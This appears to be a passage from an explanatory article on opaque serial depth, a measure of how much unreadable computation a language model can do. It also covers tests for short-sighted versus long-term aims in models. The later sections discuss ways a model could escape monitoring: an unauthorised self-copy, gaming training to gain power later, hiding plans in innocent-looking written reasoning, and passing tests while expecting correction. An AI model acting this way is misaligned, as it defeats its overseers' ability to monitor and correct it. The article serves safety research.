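Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest text each model accepts:

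| Model | Parameters | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The bound also grows slowly with text length. For the smallest model and a text of T tokens, it is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, so doubling the length adds 8 steps.

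The researchers also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, while a calculation by hand can take hours. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than the hand-calculated ones. The program needs only the architecture, so designers can compare two designs before training either.

They used it to compare ordinary "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The one tested had 91 billion parameters, with about 11 billion active for any one token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the dense model Gemma 3 12B. Experts sit side by side, so designers can add more of them without making the model deeper.

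The comparison is not quite fair, because the mixture-of-experts figure is for a text of 512 tokens and Gemma's is for its maximum length, but by the hand-calculated formula, shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens would remove only about 130 steps. More importantly, a mixture-of-experts design doesn't guarantee a smaller bound. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of an experimental Google model, reports results from the same program for the newer Gemma 4 family. The program gave 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose name indicates about 4 billion active parameters, and only 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B.

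A network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning before it writes a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a result in complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose results are uncertain. But the result concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't give the number of steps that a particular model can plan.

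### A rule for what counts as readable

The measure depends heavily on which points people count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more definite rule. Their version, developed at Redwood Research, treats a point in the computation as readable if it meets three conditions:

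- Training on human-understandable material, such as text or code, first taught the model what to produce there.
- The model can still produce only tokens whose meanings come from that training.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal activations.

They also rule out any point that developers send gradients back through, since this could turn readable tokens into arbitrary signals.

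For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of width d and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976.

Sheffield and colleagues also work through this model in detail. In 22 of its layers, each token can draw only on the nearest 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 73 steps. The other four layers draw on the whole text and take 79 steps each, because adding up 32,768 numbers takes six more steps than adding up 512. Choosing the output token takes another 32. The total is

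22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same model, mainly because Redwood's circuits can do more in a single step. The difference does not mean the model is more or less readable, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Among open models, depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If developers increase active parameters in proportion to the square root of training compute, depth grows with the eighth root of compute. Compute for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which would multiply depth by 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double it every three to four years.

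DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much deeper than similar models, but 12,200 of its steps come from a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and contains nothing learned. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, since such a routine could not hide any reasoning. Kimi-K3 is also deeper than similar models, but because it uses a different form of attention, which they consider somewhat concerning.

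Prompting and fine-tuning hardly change this depth. A prompt changes the input and fine-tuning changes the weights, but neither adds layers or lets results return to the bottom layer without passing through a token. A longer prompt adds a few steps at most. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training and rely on it afterwards, as they could rely on the line of code that ends Holtman's simulation.

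This stability also makes the measure miss some important changes. If reinforcement learning gradually makes a model's written reasoning unintelligible, the model's depth by Redwood's definition stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that developers can settle in advance, and they recommend separate tests of whether people can still follow the reasoning.

### Reasoning in hidden states

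The bound would rise sharply if models stopped reasoning in text. In a proposed design called COCONUT, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of choosing a token, so each round adds the depth of a full pass. If Gemma 3 1B reasoned this way for 1,000 rounds, its depth would rise from 1,954 to almost two million.

A less radical change, such as looping a transformer, has a smaller effect. Running the layers k times before writing each token makes the model about k times as deep. A memory that stores activations instead of text could remove the bound altogether, because each task could continue a hidden calculation from the previous one.

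The upper bound for DiffusionGemma depends heavily on which points count as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position, which people can't read directly. Counting those numbers as unreadable gives an upper bound of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. Counting them as readable lowers the bound to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The higher figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

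Engels and colleagues tested whether the numbers contain information beyond readable guesses about words. They limited the information at each position to the eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. Neither limit reduced performance on tests of coding, mathematics and science. In 800 conversations, most of the tokens above the 3 per cent threshold matched or resembled words that ended up at or near that position. Many of the eight most likely tokens made little sense, because when the model was confident about one word, the other seven were fairly arbitrary.

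This is good evidence that people can read most of what DiffusionGemma passes between rounds. Sheffield and colleagues still class it as a deep model, because its hidden numbers never had to match material that people can understand. They also doubt that this kind of analysis will work as well on larger models. Engels and colleagues themselves warn that a different design, or much more reinforcement learning, could make the hidden states harder to read. The two groups disagree about whether to rely on a test of one trained model or on a rule that applies before training.

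Outsiders can calculate a bound only when a company publishes the design. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, they have a statement from the company's chief scientist that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They say the cause is unclear but think greater depth may have contributed.

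### Depth is not a planning horizon

Opaque serial depth limits how much unreadable step-by-step computation a model can do, but not how far ahead it can plan. Suppose a model must choose between spending $1,000 now and saving it for thirty years at 5 per cent interest. If it has learned that money grows by a factor of 4.32 over that time, it needs one multiplication and one comparison. This computation has a depth of 2 and a planning horizon of thirty years. Following a 500-step proof, by contrast, takes a long chain of steps but need not involve the future.

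A value function has the same effect, since a single learned number can represent rewards far in the future. The measure also does not detect planning done in text. Under Redwood's definition, an agent that works on a project for months and keeps written notes is no deeper than the same model translating one sentence, because people can read everything that passes between its steps.

The bound is more useful against schemes that a model has to work out for itself. Sheffield and colleagues give the examples of starting an unauthorised copy of an AI system inside a company and performing well in training to gain power later. They expect such schemes to require many dependent steps, which a shallow model would have to write down, so a monitor could read them.

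This reasoning has two weak points. A model may already have learned a deceptive strategy from human text, and could then apply it in very few steps. It may also make its written reasoning look innocent, as the loan agent did with the tone of its summaries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that developers who deliberately trained a model to hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text would eventually succeed. Low depth therefore makes a long plan more likely to leave a written trace, but someone still has to recognise that trace.

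### Testing whether a model trades accuracy now for accuracy later

The nonsense-word test, which comes from the discussion of the bank-balance agent, is one way to test for a learned limit. Researchers insert long runs of a made-up string, such as "jrzxd", into the training text. A model fails if it predicts the start of a run more often than runs actually begin.

Suppose a run of "jrzxd" begins at one position in 10,000 and lasts for 50 tokens. A model that predicts each token as accurately as possible should give "jrzxd" a probability of 0.01 per cent in ordinary text. By the usual measure of error, the first "jrzxd" would add about 9.2 to the model's total, and the other 49 would add almost nothing. Fifty ordinary tokens would add about 165 at the error rate of a small language model. A model that could steer the text into a run of nonsense would therefore have much less total error.

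The test would detect a model that uses its predictions to bring about text that is easy to predict. Such a model would be neither value-myopic nor consequence-blind. Training on existing text does not reward this behavior. The person who proposed the test doubted that GPT-3 would show it, but thought that an agent trained with a value function might.

Another participant objected that a model could produce the same result by copying patterns. If the training text contained runs of several different nonsense words, the model might learn that a strange string which appears twice usually appears again. It would then predict more nonsense without taking later errors into account. A crude model that had learned only the overall frequency of each token would also fail the test without doing any planning, because "jrzxd" makes up about 0.5 per cent of all tokens in the example, fifty times the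 rate at which runs begin.

A model could also pass while planning internally. If it has learned exactly how often runs begin, it will give the string the right probability, no matter how far ahead it plans when choosing words such as "an".

A related proposal is to ask a model to choose at random between two phrases labelled "heads" and "tails", one of which is offensive. Some prompts would ask only for the label, while others would imply that the model must then repeat the phrase. If the model avoids the offensive phrase more often when it expects to repeat its choice, it may be giving up accuracy on the label to improve its later output. To rule out other explanations, the researchers would also use pairs in which both phrases are offensive or both are harmless, and vary their order and wording.

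A critic replied that an ordinary next-token predictor would behave the same way if its prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive. The predictor would avoid the label because such an assistant probably would. Developers could then train a second model to imitate the first without the prompt, and it would show the same bias. The proposers answered that they would count the bias as evidence only if the prompt did not ask for polite answers and the model's training had covered whole responses. Someone who saw only the model's answers could not tell whether both conditions were met.

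Another critic questioned whether short-sightedness within a sentence matters for safety. Beam search, a common way of generating text, compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable. It would remove most short-sightedness within a sentence without changing the model, but seems unlikely to affect whether the model deceives anyone.

### Aims that a test gives no reason to act on

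Tests over longer periods face a more basic problem. Carlsmith's coin-collecting model will act the same way in a ten-minute test whether its goal is to collect coins for ten minutes or forever, if nothing it does in the test affects how many coins it can get later. Repeating the test a million times would not show which goal it has.

Testers could try to distinguish a model with only short-term aims from one with long-term aims by offering it 5 coins now or 50 coins tomorrow. If it waits, it probably cares about tomorrow. If it takes the 5 coins, it may have only short-term aims, but it may also doubt the offer or suspect a test. A model with long-term aims has a good reason to take the 5 coins if it expects its developers to retrain it when it waits. The robot on the grid did much the same when it went to corner A in both training runs. More tests would have produced the same result as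 long as the robot expected correction.

Waiting isn't conclusive evidence of long-term aims either, since the superrational agent in *Open Problems with Myopia* would also look far-sighted in a test.

Passing a test gives limited assurance, even for a model that hides nothing. A model that behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million decisions. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations the model will meet in use. But a chance to gain lasting power, the situation in which a long-term aim would matter most, is hard to imitate convincingly in a test.

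Looking inside the model could help, since a hidden aim has to affect its computation somewhere. But the probes that find planned rhymes detect a particular word or sound, and the measure of reward-seeking does not show how far ahead a model's aims extend. Researchers would need to recognise a long-term aim without already knowing what it is about. They would also have to repeat the search whenever developers fine-tuned the model, although fine-tuning would not change its opaque serial depth.
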